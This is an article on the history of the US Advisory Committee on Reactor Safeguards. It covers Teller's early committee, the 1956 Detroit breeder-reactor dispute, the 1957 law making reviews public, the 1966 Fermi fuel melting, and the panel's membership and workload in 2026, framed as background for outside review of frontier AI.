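# The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards: independent expert review of reactor applications, and what such a panel would mean for frontier AI

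## Why the first reactors were given an outside safety panel, 1947 to 1955

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a panel of up to 15 part-time outside experts who advise the United States government on the hazards of nuclear reactors. A 1957 law required the committee to review every application to build or run a power reactor and to publish its opinion, normally as a signed letter to the agency that grants the licenses. That agency was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) until 1975 and has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since. In November 2026 Congress and the NRC moved to narrow the committee's duties. The committee's record is also relevant to the newer question of who should examine frontier AI models, the general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability of their time, before their developers release them.

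The first version of the panel dates from June 1947, before the law required one. At the time, the government owned every reactor in the country, and the AEC had been running them for less than six months.

### What could go wrong

A reactor makes heat by splitting heavy atoms, usually uranium. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms, and control rods absorb enough neutrons to hold this chain reaction steady. *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper that committee members McCullough, Mills and Teller wrote for a 1955 United Nations conference in Geneva, describes the ways a reactor can fail.

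The first is a runaway. A small share of neutrons arrives late, which keeps the reaction manageable up to a point. Past that point, an extra 1% of neutrons per generation multiplies the power of a large reactor a thousandfold in about 0.7 seconds, too fast for any operator to react. The second is the heat that remains after shutdown. Fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, still give off about 7% of full power one second after the chain reaction stops and, by the paper's formula, about 0.7% a day later. If the cooling fails, that can be enough to melt the fuel. Molten fuel may then react chemically with water or air, which could release more energy than the runaway that set it off.

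The three authors worried mainly about the escape of fission products. None of this resembles an atomic bomb, and they thought the blast would rarely hurt anyone off the site. They compared running a reactor to "both explosive and virulent poison production under the same roof." A day after shutdown, a reactor that had been producing 250 megawatts of heat (a modest size by later standards) would still hold as much radioactivity as 300 tons of radium. Human senses cannot detect a lethal dose. Nobody had yet died in a runaway, which the authors attributed to luck.

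### An agency with two jobs

Congress created the AEC in 1946 to take over the atomic bomb program from the army. Five commissioners appointed by the president headed it. Below, "the Commission" means these commissioners and, later, their successors at the NRC. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984), the standard history of early nuclear regulation, describes an agency that put weapons first and left civilian power for later. The law gave the government a monopoly on nuclear fuel and the plants that produced or used it. Companies and universities ran the AEC's laboratories and factories under contract, but the AEC owned the reactors, paid for them, wanted the results and decided whether they were safe. It had no central regulatory office.

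The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to regulate it. An official who turned down a reactor on safety grounds was therefore also holding back an industry his agency was supposed to build up. The commissioners mostly felt the pressure to promote. Willard Libby, one of the five, warned his colleagues in early 1955 that atomic power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation." Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the House and Senate committee that oversaw the AEC, had considered giving the two jobs to separate agencies but had practical reasons not to. Few people understood reactors, so both agencies would have hired from the same small pool, and a separate regulator might have worked at cross-purposes with the developers before there was an industry to regulate. In Mazuzan and Walker's reading,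 the conflict of interest seemed a minor drawback at the time.

Under the licensing system that grew out of the 1954 act, a company traditionally needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating license before it runs one. At each step, the applicant submits a technical case for the plant's safety, and the agency's full-time regulatory staff evaluate it and write up their findings. The committee then reviews the application and the staff's work and advises the Commission, which makes the final decision. The committee can object to a license but cannot refuse one. Most of this routine took shape before 1954, on reactors that did not need a license.

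### Teller's committee

In June 1947 the AEC asked a group of atomic experts, the Reactor Safeguard Committee, to judge the hazards of the reactors that its laboratories and contractors wanted to build. The committee, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller, made its recommendations to the general manager, who ran the agency from day to day. It had very little operating experience to draw on. Teller later wrote that other industries had been able to learn safety from their accidents because each did limited harm. An error in making a car might kill one to ten people and an error in an airplane's safety devices 150, but a reactor that released its contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city. With reactors, he wrote, "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic."

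The committee asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and to design equipment that would prevent it. The members then tried to think of something worse. If they came up with a plausible accident that the designer had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate. The first engineer on the committee disliked this approach from the start and told Teller that safeguards should rest on experience rather than theory, and that reactors were too new for anyone to set safeguards yet. He resigned after the first meeting, citing other duties. His objection was fair, since a panel that reasons from imagination can't know which of its fears are realistic, but the experience he wanted would have had to come from accidents.

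Teller recalled that the committee was about as popular, and as necessary, as a traffic cop. Friends who were impatient for new reactors called it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention" and teased him about his post in the AEC's "Brake Department." In Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023), former NRC chairman Richard Meserve traces the present committee's readiness to take unpopular positions to this first group. The AEC welcomed the committee's frankness up to a point, but the commissioners decided for themselves how to weigh safety against the rest of the reactor program, without asking the committee.

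By 1951 the AEC had turned Teller's procedure into a standard document, the hazards summary report. The contractor had to describe the reactor, the site and the plan of operation, list every known hazardous feature with the calculations and assumptions used to assess it, and estimate how much radioactive material a failure would release and what damage would follow. The report also had to cover drainage, earthquakes, weather, and the people and vital industries within range. AEC staff read it first and passed it to the committee with comments. When neither the report nor the comments contained anything new, the committee gave its judgment without a formal meeting. For a new type of reactor, or a major issue, it called in the staff and the contractor to answer questions.

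### Safety by distance

Imagining accidents did not tell the AEC where to put a reactor. The wartime answer had been emptiness. For Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, engineers wanted a reservation of about 700 square miles and no town of more than 1,000 people within 20 miles, according to History Associates' *History of the Production Complex* (1987), a study for the Department of Energy. By 1948 Teller's committee had replaced such rough limits with a rule that depended on the reactor's power:

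R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius in miles of the exclusion area, the land around the reactor that its operator must control, and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts.

The committee derived this rule by assuming an accident in which half of the fission products escape, with nothing to contain them, and drift outward in a cloud. After allowing for weather and the time needed to evacuate, a person at the edge of the exclusion area would receive 300 roentgens over the whole body. Mazuzan and Walker call the rule extremely conservative, which is true of the accident it assumed but far from true of the dose it allowed. When the AEC's staff drafted a new siting rule in 1960, they allowed 25 rem at the boundary in the first two hours, roughly a twelfth as much.

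The square root makes sense if the dose falls off with about the square of the distance, because a reactor four times as powerful then needs only twice the radius. The land area needed grows in direct proportion to power, at about 200 acres per megawatt of heat. History Associates print the same formula but mistakenly describe the radius as directly proportional to power.

| Reactor | Heat output | Exclusion radius | Area inside |
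|---|---|---|---|
| Small campus reactor | 10 kW | 0.03 miles (about 170 feet) | 2 acres |
| Early experimental reactor | 10 MW | 1 mile | 3 square miles |
| The Geneva paper's example | 250 MW | 5 miles | 79 square miles |
| Large commercial power reactor | 3,000 MW | 17 miles | 940 square miles |

A college could fit the first of these behind a fence. The last, which would supply about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, would need more empty land than the engineers had wanted for all of Hanford. Around the exclusion area the committee drew a "hazard area," where people could live but it wanted no large or industrially important center of population. It gave no formula for the outer limit because the danger varied by direction with local weather, terrain, water and earthquake risk.

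The government could afford to build plutonium reactors far from where people lived. In 1949 the AEC also chose a remote part of Idaho as a testing station for its experimental reactors. Electric utilities couldn't build in such remote places, because their customers lived in cities and sending power over long distances was expensive. A rule that kept large reactors 17 miles from the nearest resident would have excluded much of the market that the 1954 act was meant to open.

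The solution was containment, and it came from a reactor that fit the rule poorly. The AEC and the committee had approved a site at West Milton, New York, in late 1947. History Associates report a general worry that the reactor might never run at the power its research required, because the city of Schenectady lay at the edge of the calculated safety zone. General Electric's designers put the reactor inside a large steel shell. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, soon enclosed one of its own reactors in a gastight concrete building, and nearly all later American power reactors had some form of containment.

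The formula was based on the assumption that nothing would hold the fission products in, so containment undermined it. A contained reactor could clearly be built closer to a town, but nobody could calculate how much closer, and the AEC set no standard for how far containment could make up for a shorter distance. It judged each site case by case, which left much more to the opinion of the experts, and so to the committee, than a numerical rule had.

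### The first civilian case

North Carolina State College wanted a teaching and research reactor in the middle of its busy campus. The reactor became the world's first civilian one, and Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, tells its story in *Part II*, the second half of a short NRC account. The AEC was keen to see it built but had no procedure for approving a reactor that wasn't its own, so it turned to Teller's committee.

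The committee asked the college for a hazards summary report covering a runaway reaction, the leaks and accidental exposures of ordinary operation, and a large radioactive release after a fire, sabotage or an earthquake. It also wanted an inherently safe reactor that did not depend on good behavior. The college proposed a "water boiler," a small reactor whose fuel is a uranium compound dissolved in water. As the solution heats up, the chain reaction weakens, which tends to stop a surge in power. People at the time thought the design had a "student-proof" margin of safety. The college added interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and very dense concrete shielding to discourage saboteurs.

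Timing was harder, because the college could not commit money to a long project without early approval, and could not show a complete design until it had committed the money. The AEC split the decision into two stages. Once the college had settled the most important safety questions in the design, it could start building, and the AEC signed a contract to supply enriched uranium. The AEC then held back the fuel until the college had resolved the remaining questions and the reactor had passed a final inspection. The chain reaction started in September 1953.

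Wellock notes that this two-step approval closely resembles the later construction permit and operating license. Before there was a licensing law, the AEC's power came from owning the fuel. A weakness of early approval is that the builder has spent most of the money by the second decision, so a refusal costs far more than it would have at the start. The college's small reactor did not expose this weakness. Clifford Beck, the physicist who had launched the project, joined the AEC a few years later and became head of the branch that evaluated reactor hazards.

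### One committee, on the AEC's terms

By then the AEC had a second panel, the Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems. It dates from late 1950 according to the NRC's *ACRS History*, and from 1949 according to McCullough, who had chaired it, and his colleagues. The committee was meant to weigh the technical hazards that Teller's group identified against other features of a site, such as nearby population, property values, water and earthquakes. In practice the two panels kept facing the same questions, because whether a site was acceptable depended on the reactor, and after West Milton the design of the building could make up for the location. The AEC merged them in July 1953 as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. C. Rogers McCullough, a chemist from the Monsanto Chemical Company, became chair, and Teller stayed on as a member.

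The members in 1955 included professors from Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins, a Weather Bureau meteorologist, an insurance man from Travelers, and several people from chemical and oil companies. They were outsiders in that they did not work for the AEC, but some worked for its contractors. Mark Mills, the second author of the Geneva paper, for example, was at the Livermore weapons laboratory, which the University of California ran for the agency.

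The committee's part-time members soon had more work than they could handle. Teller's committee had met 20 times in six years; its successor held seven full meetings in about a year up to April 1955, besides subcommittee sessions on particular reactors. That month the AEC created a full-time staff to evaluate reactor hazards. When the staff moved to the new licensing division later that year, it had only one reactor engineer and one reactor physicist, but within a year of the move it had 14 professionals. Alfonso Tammaro, who first supervised the staff, hoped that the committee, which was still doing much of the analysis itself, would in time become purely advisory.

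The AEC's general counsel told the Joint Committee in 1955 that the agency's safety record owed much to the safeguards committee's strict criteria. The AEC sent the safeguards committee every reactor safety question that came up, but only by custom. It had set the committee up by its own decision and could have narrowed the committee's work or abolished it in the same way. No statute entitled the members to see an application or obliged the Commission to answer their objections. Their reports were internal papers, so residents of a town next to a proposed reactor had no right to learn that the government's own experts had doubts about it. Congress changed this in 1957, after a dispute over a reactor near Detroit in which the committee objected and the AEC tried to keep the objection secret.

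## The 1956 Detroit reactor dispute and the law that made review compulsory and public

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company asked the AEC for a permit to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, within commuting distance of Detroit. The company was a consortium of utilities headed by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison. A breeder turns ordinary uranium into plutonium and can make more fuel than it uses. It relies on fast neutrons, which most reactors slow down, and it produces a lot of heat in a small core. In this design, liquid sodium carried the heat away.

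The safeguards committee had been looking at the plans since March 1955, as Mazuzan and Walker recount. A three-man subcommittee under Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist, provisionally accepted the site and did not ask the company to test a prototype at a remote site first. The full committee was more worried when it met that June. The company's safety case rested on calculations, and the members wanted experiments to confirm them before such a reactor ran so close to a populated area.

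Five months later an experiment went wrong at the AEC's small Experimental Breeder Reactor-I (EBR-I) in Idaho, the main source of data on fast reactors. Under some conditions heat strengthened the reactor's chain reaction, the opposite of what happened in North Carolina State's water boiler. On November 29, 1955, scientists were investigating this by raising the power while cutting the flow of coolant, and they knew that fuel might melt. When the time came to stop, the operator misunderstood the signal and used the slow control rods instead of the fast ones. The chief scientist noticed and hit the fast shutdown, but part of the core melted during the incident, which lasted two seconds in all.

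### What the committee did not know

The committee reviewed the Detroit application on June 3, 1956, and its chairman, McCullough, sent its conclusions to the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Fields, three days later. The members had seen no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but they found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it would be safe. The design went further beyond existing technology than that of any other industrial reactor of similar power. The company hoped to start the reactor in 1959 or 1960, and the committee doubted that the necessary evidence would exist by then unless the AEC expanded its own research on fast reactors.

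The letter specified what evidence was missing. Several of the tests were oscillator experiments, in which operators slightly raise and lower the rate of the chain reaction at low power and measure the response. Hans Bethe, the physicist who advised the company, later testified that tests at 50 to 100 megawatts could reveal an instability that would become dangerous only at 300 megawatts.

| What the committee did not know | What it asked for |
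|---|---|
| Whether heat could strengthen the chain reaction, as in EBR-I | A new EBR-I core whose fuel rods could not bow, and oscillator studies of the Detroit design on a simulator |
| Whether the effects that weaken a hot chain reaction would always prevent melting | More simulator and oscillator studies, then a gradual start-up of the finished reactor with measurements along the way |
| Whether melted fuel could collect into a new critical mass and break the containment | Theoretical work, and mock-ups of a suddenly melting core and the structure around it |
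| How a large, high-powered fast reactor behaves in operation | Faster work on a bigger experimental breeder, EBR-II, and its conversion into a true prototype if the containment question stayed open |

All the members agreed to the letter, but their opinions varied more widely than it showed. Brooks told AEC officials on June 21 that he was about 95% confident in the experimental program, while some colleagues were as little as 50% confident. Some wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed. Brooks thought the committee should take the most conservative view of the hazard and leave the Commission to decide how much risk the project was worth.

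Brooks then wrote to the committee's secretary that new technologies always produce surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that can still affect safety. The listed experiments would answer questions somebody had already thought to ask, but he wanted a prototype mainly to find the problems nobody had thought of.

### How the letter came out

The letter became public because two commissioners told a House appropriations subcommittee more than their colleagues wanted. On June 28 Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, defended the pace of private reactor projects and mentioned that he would attend the Detroit groundbreaking on August 8, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to issue the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read the advisory committee's conclusions into the record to support a request for more research money. Murray also went to Senator Clinton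 Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. By Anderson's account, he did so because he believed the AEC meant to ignore the warning. Murray and Strauss often opposed each other, and Mazuzan and Walker think their animosity probably played a part.

Anderson demanded the letter. The law required the AEC to keep his committee "fully and currently informed," and he argued that people living near a proposed reactor had a right to the facts about its hazards. Fields and Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, feared that releasing the letter would set a precedent for exposing every internal recommendation. Price added that he had misread the letter until he discussed it with members of the safeguards committee. On July 13 the AEC sent Anderson a copy and asked him to keep it "administratively confidential." He had it returned the same day. When Michigan's governor, G. Mennen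 Williams, also asked for a copy, Fields refused and offered him the public parts of the application instead.

Price had already given the company a copy of the whole letter in mid-June, nearly four months before the reactor's neighbors could read it. The commissioners learned this only in October, and it left them without a case for secrecy. They released the letter and told the Joint Committee that the request for confidentiality had been a mistake.

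By then the permit was two months old. In July the company had amended its application to promise many of the tests the committee wanted. The regulatory staff agreed with the committee that nobody could yet assure safe operation, but was more optimistic that research would settle the open questions before the reactor ran. On August 1 the Commission voted three to one to grant a construction permit, with Murray against. The fifth commissioner, the mathematician John von Neumann, was gravely ill. Commissioner Harold Vance had the word "conditional" added to the permit and admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily let anyone build before it was satisfied about safety. The majority refused to mention the split vote in the press release.

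The committee had doubted that anyone could promise safe operation on the company's schedule, and the AEC let the company build while the question was still being investigated. A week later, McCullough told his members that he did not think the Commission had gone against their advice, and called the outcome "temporarily a happy solution." The usual summary, that the AEC overrode its experts, is therefore too simple. But before deciding, the AEC had refused to give the committee's letter to Michigan's governor and had asked the Joint Committee to keep it confidential.

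### The unions go to court

On August 31 three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo petitioned the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. They had political as well as safety reasons, since organized labor wanted the government rather than private utilities to develop atomic power. The AEC granted the hearing, its first on a reactor's safety, but let construction continue.

The hearing ran on and off from January to August 1957. The previous December, Price had warned the AEC's consultants that testifying voluntarily might break conflict-of-interest laws. Fields later explained that the warning was narrower than it sounded, but it had already deterred the experts, and no atomic expert volunteered to testify for the unions. Their lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, made his case by cross-examining McCullough, Brooks and two other committee members. All four said that research had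 advanced since June 1956, but they stood by the letter.

The AEC upheld the permit in December 1958 and again, in its final ruling, in May 1959. It promised not to license operation until it had satisfactory answers to the committee's questions. A federal appeals court sided with the unions in 1960, holding that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven to two on June 12, 1961. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion allowed the AEC to put off a definitive finding until the operating license, and did not rule on whether the Detroit reactor was safe. Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant." The small campus reactor had not exposed this weakness of two-step approval.

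### Should the experts' advice be public?

Without waiting for the courts, Anderson ordered a staff study of the AEC's licensing in August 1956. It appeared the following spring as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Study of AEC procedures and organization in licensing of reactor facilities* (1957). In March 1957 he introduced a bill to give the safeguards committee a basis in law and require it to review every power reactor and publish its reports.

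The AEC mainly objected that advisers would be less frank if they expected their reports to be published. Commissioner Willard Libby also doubted that the AEC could keep highly qualified members if the public might learn their individual positions. Price considered the reports unsuitable for the public because technical men had written them for other technical men, and he preferred to publish summaries by his own staff. Strauss worried about setting a precedent, since the same argument could justify publishing the AEC's advice on weapons testing. Fields expected the extra work to crowd out the committee's help with safety standards.

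The committee was divided about publicity. When McCullough telephoned the members in November 1956, they agreed to let the Joint Committee see the reports it had requested, but most did not want this to become routine.

Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, summarize the testimony from outside the AEC. Hubert Yount, a vice president of the insurer Liberty Mutual, wanted a strong and impartial committee but feared experts would decline to serve if their reports could draw them into public controversy. The American Public Power Association, which represented publicly owned utilities, wanted the reports published so that residents could judge a project with the help of disinterested experts. It cited the Detroit case and called the AEC's attitude a "paternalistic philosophy."

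The Joint Committee's staff thought it unreasonable to suppose that experts would change the substance of their findings because others would read them. The staff also thought a published report would give the parties at a hearing something definite to cross-examine. They did not expect large or novel reactors to become numerous soon, and thought other employees could help with the workload if they did.

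The Detroit case partly supported both sides. Four members stood by their letter in public testimony, which is some evidence that publicity does not make experts retreat, although the lawyer questioning them wanted them to stand by it. But they had written the letter for internal use, so the case could not show whether they would have been as blunt in a public one. Brooks gave officials the most candid information, that confidence ranged from 95% to 50%, in a private meeting rather than in the letter. Neither the staff nor the power association had much of an answer to Yount's worry about who would agree to join.

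Vance, who had voted for the permit, came to favor releasing the reports that the Joint Committee had requested. He told his colleagues in November 1956 that if the AEC withheld them, the public would have to rely on the AEC alone to judge whether power reactors were safe.

### Why insurers and General Electric backed the committee

Insurers normally set premiums from records of past losses, but power reactors had none. In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory gave the AEC a study estimating that a severe reactor accident near a city could, at worst, kill 3,400 people and cause about $7 billion in property damage. The study described the probability as exceedingly low but stated that nobody knew how low. The insurance pools had just quoted $250,000 a year to cover one large plant, General Electric's Dresden project in Illinois, basing their rates on factors such as the reactor's type,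 size, location and containment.

An insurer in that position needs each reactor examined by someone competent who isn't trying to sell it. According to Bowen and colleagues, the Joint Committee's staff reported that the insurance industry regarded the safeguards committee's continued existence as an "integral component" of private coverage. Charles Haugh, another Liberty Mutual vice president, welcomed the bill because it would keep the committee going.

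General Electric could not sell reactors without insurance. Francis McCune, who ran its atomic business, testified that the company would stop work on Dresden unless Congress also limited the industry's liability. He supported giving the committee formal status and publishing its reports, but he wanted Congress to think carefully about how the committee's role would differ from that of the regulatory staff. General Electric's interest in the committee probably followed from the insurers', because a committee that made reactors easier to insure would help the company sell them.

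Anderson used this to get his bill through by attaching it to the liability legislation that the industry and the AEC badly wanted. Fields still disliked the committee provisions but advised the commissioners to accept the package, and they did.

### What the 1957 law required

President Eisenhower signed *Pub. Law 85-256* on September 2, 1957. It limited liability and required a public hearing on each application for a power or test reactor. Two other provisions, both amendments to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, dealt with the committee.

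Section 29 established the committee, with "a maximum of fifteen members appointed by the Commission for terms of four years ..." The members chose their own chairman. They received a daily fee for the time they worked, plus expenses. Their duties were to:

- review the safety studies and license applications referred to them, and report on them;
- advise the Commission on the hazards of proposed or existing reactors;
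- advise it on whether proposed safety standards were adequate;
- do whatever else the Commission requested.

Section 29 also extended to committee members an existing provision that relaxed conflict-of-interest rules for the AEC's part-time advisers. Without it, many people from industry could not have served.

Section 182b required the committee to "review each application" of certain kinds, whether or not anyone thought it raised a new issue.

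| Type of application | Committee review |
|---|---|
| Commercial reactor (section 103) | Always |
| Reactor for developing industrial or commercial uses, such as an early power plant (section 104b) | Always |
| Testing reactor (section 104c) | Always |
| Other research reactor (section 104c) | Only if the Commission referred it |
| Reactor for medical therapy (section 104a) | Only if the Commission referred it |

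The AEC applied this to both construction permits and operating licenses, so the committee reviewed each plant at least twice. The AEC also sent the committee changes to existing permits and licenses, a burden that Congress lifted in 1962.

The committee had to submit a report on each application. The report became part of the official record and, except for classified information, had to be "available to the public." The AEC could no longer withhold a report because it was embarrassing or because the Commission had not made up its mind. The duty did not extend to minutes, drafts or votes, so a future committee could still combine a spread from 50% to 95% among its members into one agreed text.

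The act did not give the committee a veto. Representative Chet Holifield, a member of the Joint Committee, proposed an amendment on the House floor that would have let an unfavorable report block a license, which he said would give the committee "some teeth." The House overwhelmingly rejected it. The act also did not require the Commission to reply to a report or explain why it disagreed. Under this law, the same three commissioners could have approved the Detroit permit, but the committee's full report would have been public when they did.

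The Commission also appointed every member of the committee, and the act set no qualifications. The act capped membership at fifteen but set no minimum, so the Commission could shrink the committee by leaving seats empty. It provided no separate staff or budget. Fixed terms gave members some protection, but the act did not restrict the Commission's power to remove them or require it to reappoint them. The committee was only loosely separated from the Commission's staff. By the 1957 hearing, McCullough was both chairman of the committee and Price's deputy in the licensing division.

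### The fuel melts, October 1966

The Detroit reactor, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, first ran in 1963, about three years later than planned, so the committee had been right to doubt the schedule. The operators tested the reactor at very low power for two years. After the AEC licensed it for high power in December 1965, they raised the output in steps, reaching 100 megawatts of heat in July 1966. This was much like the gradual start-up the committee had asked for ten years earlier.

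During those months the operators saw abnormal temperatures in parts of the core. According to Touran (2022), they suspected that something was blocking the coolant and rearranged some of the fuel assemblies to investigate. On October 5 they were slowly raising the power again. At 31 megawatts, according to Tashimo (1970) in *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work*, they noticed that the control rods were further out than they should have been, that coolant was leaving several assemblies too hot, and that a detector was picking up fission products. They shut the reactor down in an orderly way.

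Fuel in two assemblies had melted, nearly 40% of one and about 25% of the other, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. It melted because a piece of zirconium had come loose below the core and blocked about 97% of the coolant flow to those assemblies. The builders had installed the piece in 1959 as part of a structure meant to limit the damage if the reactor vessel broke or lost its coolant.

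Little of this matched the accidents the committee had described in its letter. Heat had not made the chain reaction run away, as it had in EBR-I. The melted fuel had not collected into a new critical mass, and nothing tested the containment. The experiments the committee listed were aimed at those dangers, and none would have found a badly fastened piece of metal. The slow start-up did help. It produced odd temperature readings months before the accident, although the operators restarted the reactor without finding the cause, and it meant that the fuel failed at less than a sixth of the reactor's licensed power.

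The accident was much closer to what Brooks had warned about, a surprise in a trivial detail. His remedy, a prototype, might not have caught the fault, because it would have revealed it only if it had contained the same part. The operators also had a precedent in the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California, another sodium-cooled reactor, where a coolant blockage partly melted the core in 1959. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* treats the Detroit accident as a repeat of that one in almost every key respect. The Detroit engineers removed the remaining zirconium pieces and installed an instrument to detect such faults early only after their own fuel had melted.

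## Choosing part-time members and keeping them independent

The 1957 act did not require the Commission to appoint experts like Harvey Brooks, whose warning about trivial details came closest to describing the Detroit accident.

### The ten members of 1957

The NRC's *ACRS Committee Membership List* gives ten names for 1957. The jobs below come from a report the Atomic Energy Commission published that July, shortly before the act became law.

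| Member | Employer | Job |
|---|---|---|
| C. Rogers McCullough, chairman | AEC | Deputy director for hazards evaluation |
| Reuel Stratton, vice chairman | Travelers Insurance | Assistant director of research |
| Manson Benedict | MIT | Professor of chemical engineering |
| Harvey Brooks | Harvard | Physicist in the engineering division |
| Willard Conner | Hercules Powder Company | Manager in the research department |
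| Richard Doan | Phillips Petroleum | Manager of the atomic energy division in Idaho |
| Mark Mills | University of California | Physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory |
| Kenneth Osborn | Allied Chemical and Dye | Manager of industrial development |
| Donald Rogers | Allied Chemical and Dye | Manager of central engineering |
| Abel Wolman | Johns Hopkins | Head of sanitary engineering and water resources |

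None of them worked for a company that sold reactors or for a utility that wanted to buy one. Four came from chemical and oil companies, which made sense because hardly anyone had run a power reactor, and chemical manufacturers had experience with plants that could explode or poison people nearby. Stratton, a chemical engineer, had directed safety engineering at the army's munitions plants and helped investigate large explosions.

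The members had closer ties to the AEC than to the reactor business. Doan, like Mills, worked for a contractor that ran AEC facilities, so with McCullough at least three of the ten depended on the agency for their income. The new committee also covered fewer fields than the one it replaced. In July the old committee still included a Weather Bureau meteorologist, Harry Wexler, and a radiologist, Hymer Friedell. Neither is on the NRC's list of members of the new committee, which includes no specialist in weather or medicine.

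### The nine members of 2026

By January 2026 the committee had nine members, according to the NRC's *ACRS Full Committee and Subcommittee Structure* (2026). The NRC's August 2025 biographies, *ACRS Membership*, cover eight of them. The ninth, Kammerer, joined later.

| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| Gregory Halnon, chairman | Nuclear plant manager and executive, now a consultant |
| David Petti, vice chairman | Nuclear fuels and materials at Idaho National Laboratory |
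| Craig Harrington, member-at-large | 23 years at a Texas nuclear plant, then the utilities' research institute |
| Walter Kirchner | Reactor design and safety at Los Alamos and Argonne laboratories |
| Robert Martin | Safety analysis for existing and advanced reactors |
| Scott Palmtag | Reactor physics in industry, now a research professor |
| Thomas Roberts | 36 years at the headquarters of the navy's reactor program |
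| Matthew Sunseri | Former chief executive of a nuclear plant operator, now a consultant |

All eight made their careers in nuclear technology, so they can follow a reactor application in much more detail than a powder company's research manager could have in 1957. But people who trained and worked in one industry are more likely to share its assumptions, and none of the eight came from insurance, the chemical industry or public health. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs outside panels that advise federal agencies, requires a balance of viewpoints, but the NRC can balance plant managers against laboratory scientists and still choose only people from the nuclear field.

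Two members, Vicki Bier and Vesna Dimitrijevic, left between August 2025 and January 2026. Both specialized in estimating the risk of accidents. Bier had also worked on risk in the chemical and aerospace industries, which made her the closest equivalent to the outsiders of 1957.

The NRC wants the committee to cover eleven fields:

- accident analysis;
- the flow of heat and coolant;
- nuclear fuels;
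- reactor physics;
- materials;
- equipment reliability;
- earthquakes and structures;
- digital controls and electrical systems;
- human factors;
- probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are;
- plant operations and regulation.

The committee has nine members, so some have to cover more than one field, and a single departure can leave a field uncovered. The committee assigns a lead member to each reactor design it expects to review. In January 2026 there were 14 such designs, and Kirchner was the lead member for three.

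### How a member gets a seat

The committee needs the Commission's approval to advertise an empty seat. Marissa Bailey, the executive director of the committee's support office, asked for that approval in April in *Request to Solicit for the Appointment of a New Member* (Bailey, 2026). Three members' terms were due to end in mid-2027, and one of the three, the only member whose main expertise was in advanced fuels and high-temperature materials, did not want another term. Bailey asked more than a year ahead because filling a seat can take up to a year.

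The Commission agreed, and the advertisement appeared on May 1 as the Federal Register's *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee* (2026). The Commission wanted one person with experience in several areas, including new coolants such as molten salt, fuels, passive safety features, high-temperature alloys and international standards. Candidates had to be US citizens, pass a security check and be available about 100 days a year. Few people are likely to meet all these conditions.

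Under the NRC's *Bylaws* (2026), which the committee approved in March, members can recommend candidates to a screening panel or directly to the Commission. The law does not limit the number of terms, but members normally serve no more than three. When a term runs out, the executive director consults the committee's officers and starts the reappointment process for members who meet the criteria, which include contribution and "professionalism." The Commission then decides. In August 2024, it appointed Harrington and Palmtag and reappointed Kirchner and Sunseri (Nuclear News, *NRC appoints new members to ACRS*, 2024).

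The members elect their chairman each year by secret ballot, and the winner needs the votes of more than half of them. If they cannot agree, they draw lots among the remaining candidates. Nobody may serve more than two one-year terms in a row, and two-thirds of the members can remove a chairman early. The Commission appoints all the members, but these rules keep it from rewarding or punishing a chairman directly.

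### About 100 days a year

Members are special government employees, a legal category for people who work for the government at most 130 days in any 365-day period. They can keep other jobs.

The limit determines how much work the committee can do. In fiscal 2023 it had 12 members, so the maximum was:

12 members × 130 days = 1,560 member-days

This maximum equals the work of six people working every weekday of the year. Bowen and colleagues report that the committee produced 22 reports that year and held 57 meetings, 10 of the full committee and 47 of subcommittees. The maximum is therefore about 71 member-days per report, including time in meetings. If members worked the 100 days that the NRC asks of candidates, the total was 1,200 member-days, or about 55 per report.

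Meetings take up much of that time. If full meetings last three days with every member present, and subcommittee meetings last one day with half the members present, meetings would use 642 of the 1,200 member-days. That would leave 558 for reading, analysis and drafting, or about 25 per report. Some reports need far more time than others, since reviewing a short technical report may take only two meetings and reviewing a complete reactor design may take dozens. The members can't repeat the regulatory staff's evaluation in this time, so they have to pick the questions that matter most. Nine members have at most 1,170 days a year between them, a quarter less than the committee had in 2023.

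Bowen and colleagues conclude that the members bring extensive experience at limited cost. In fiscal 2023 the NRC paid the members $836,000 in total, about $70,000 each. It paid the committee's federal staff, the equivalent of 23 full-time employees, $3.957 million, or about $172,000 each.

Part-time service is also supposed to attract people who still work in their field, and so know the latest work, and who have another income, and so can afford to lose the seat. Among the 2026 members, the financial independence is easier to see than the current work in the field. Few employers would give up an employee for a hundred days, which is nearly two-fifths of a working year, and an engineer at a reactor company would have to sit out the reviews of that company's designs. This probably helps explain why several members are consultants or have retired from a long first career. In 1957, by contrast,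 nearly all the members had full-time jobs elsewhere.

### Members with ties to the industry

The NRC does not exclude candidates who work for the nuclear industry or have money in it. It considers how many reviews a candidate would have to miss, and it may require the person to sell shares or give up contracts or grants before joining. Members disclose their finances and take ethics training every year.

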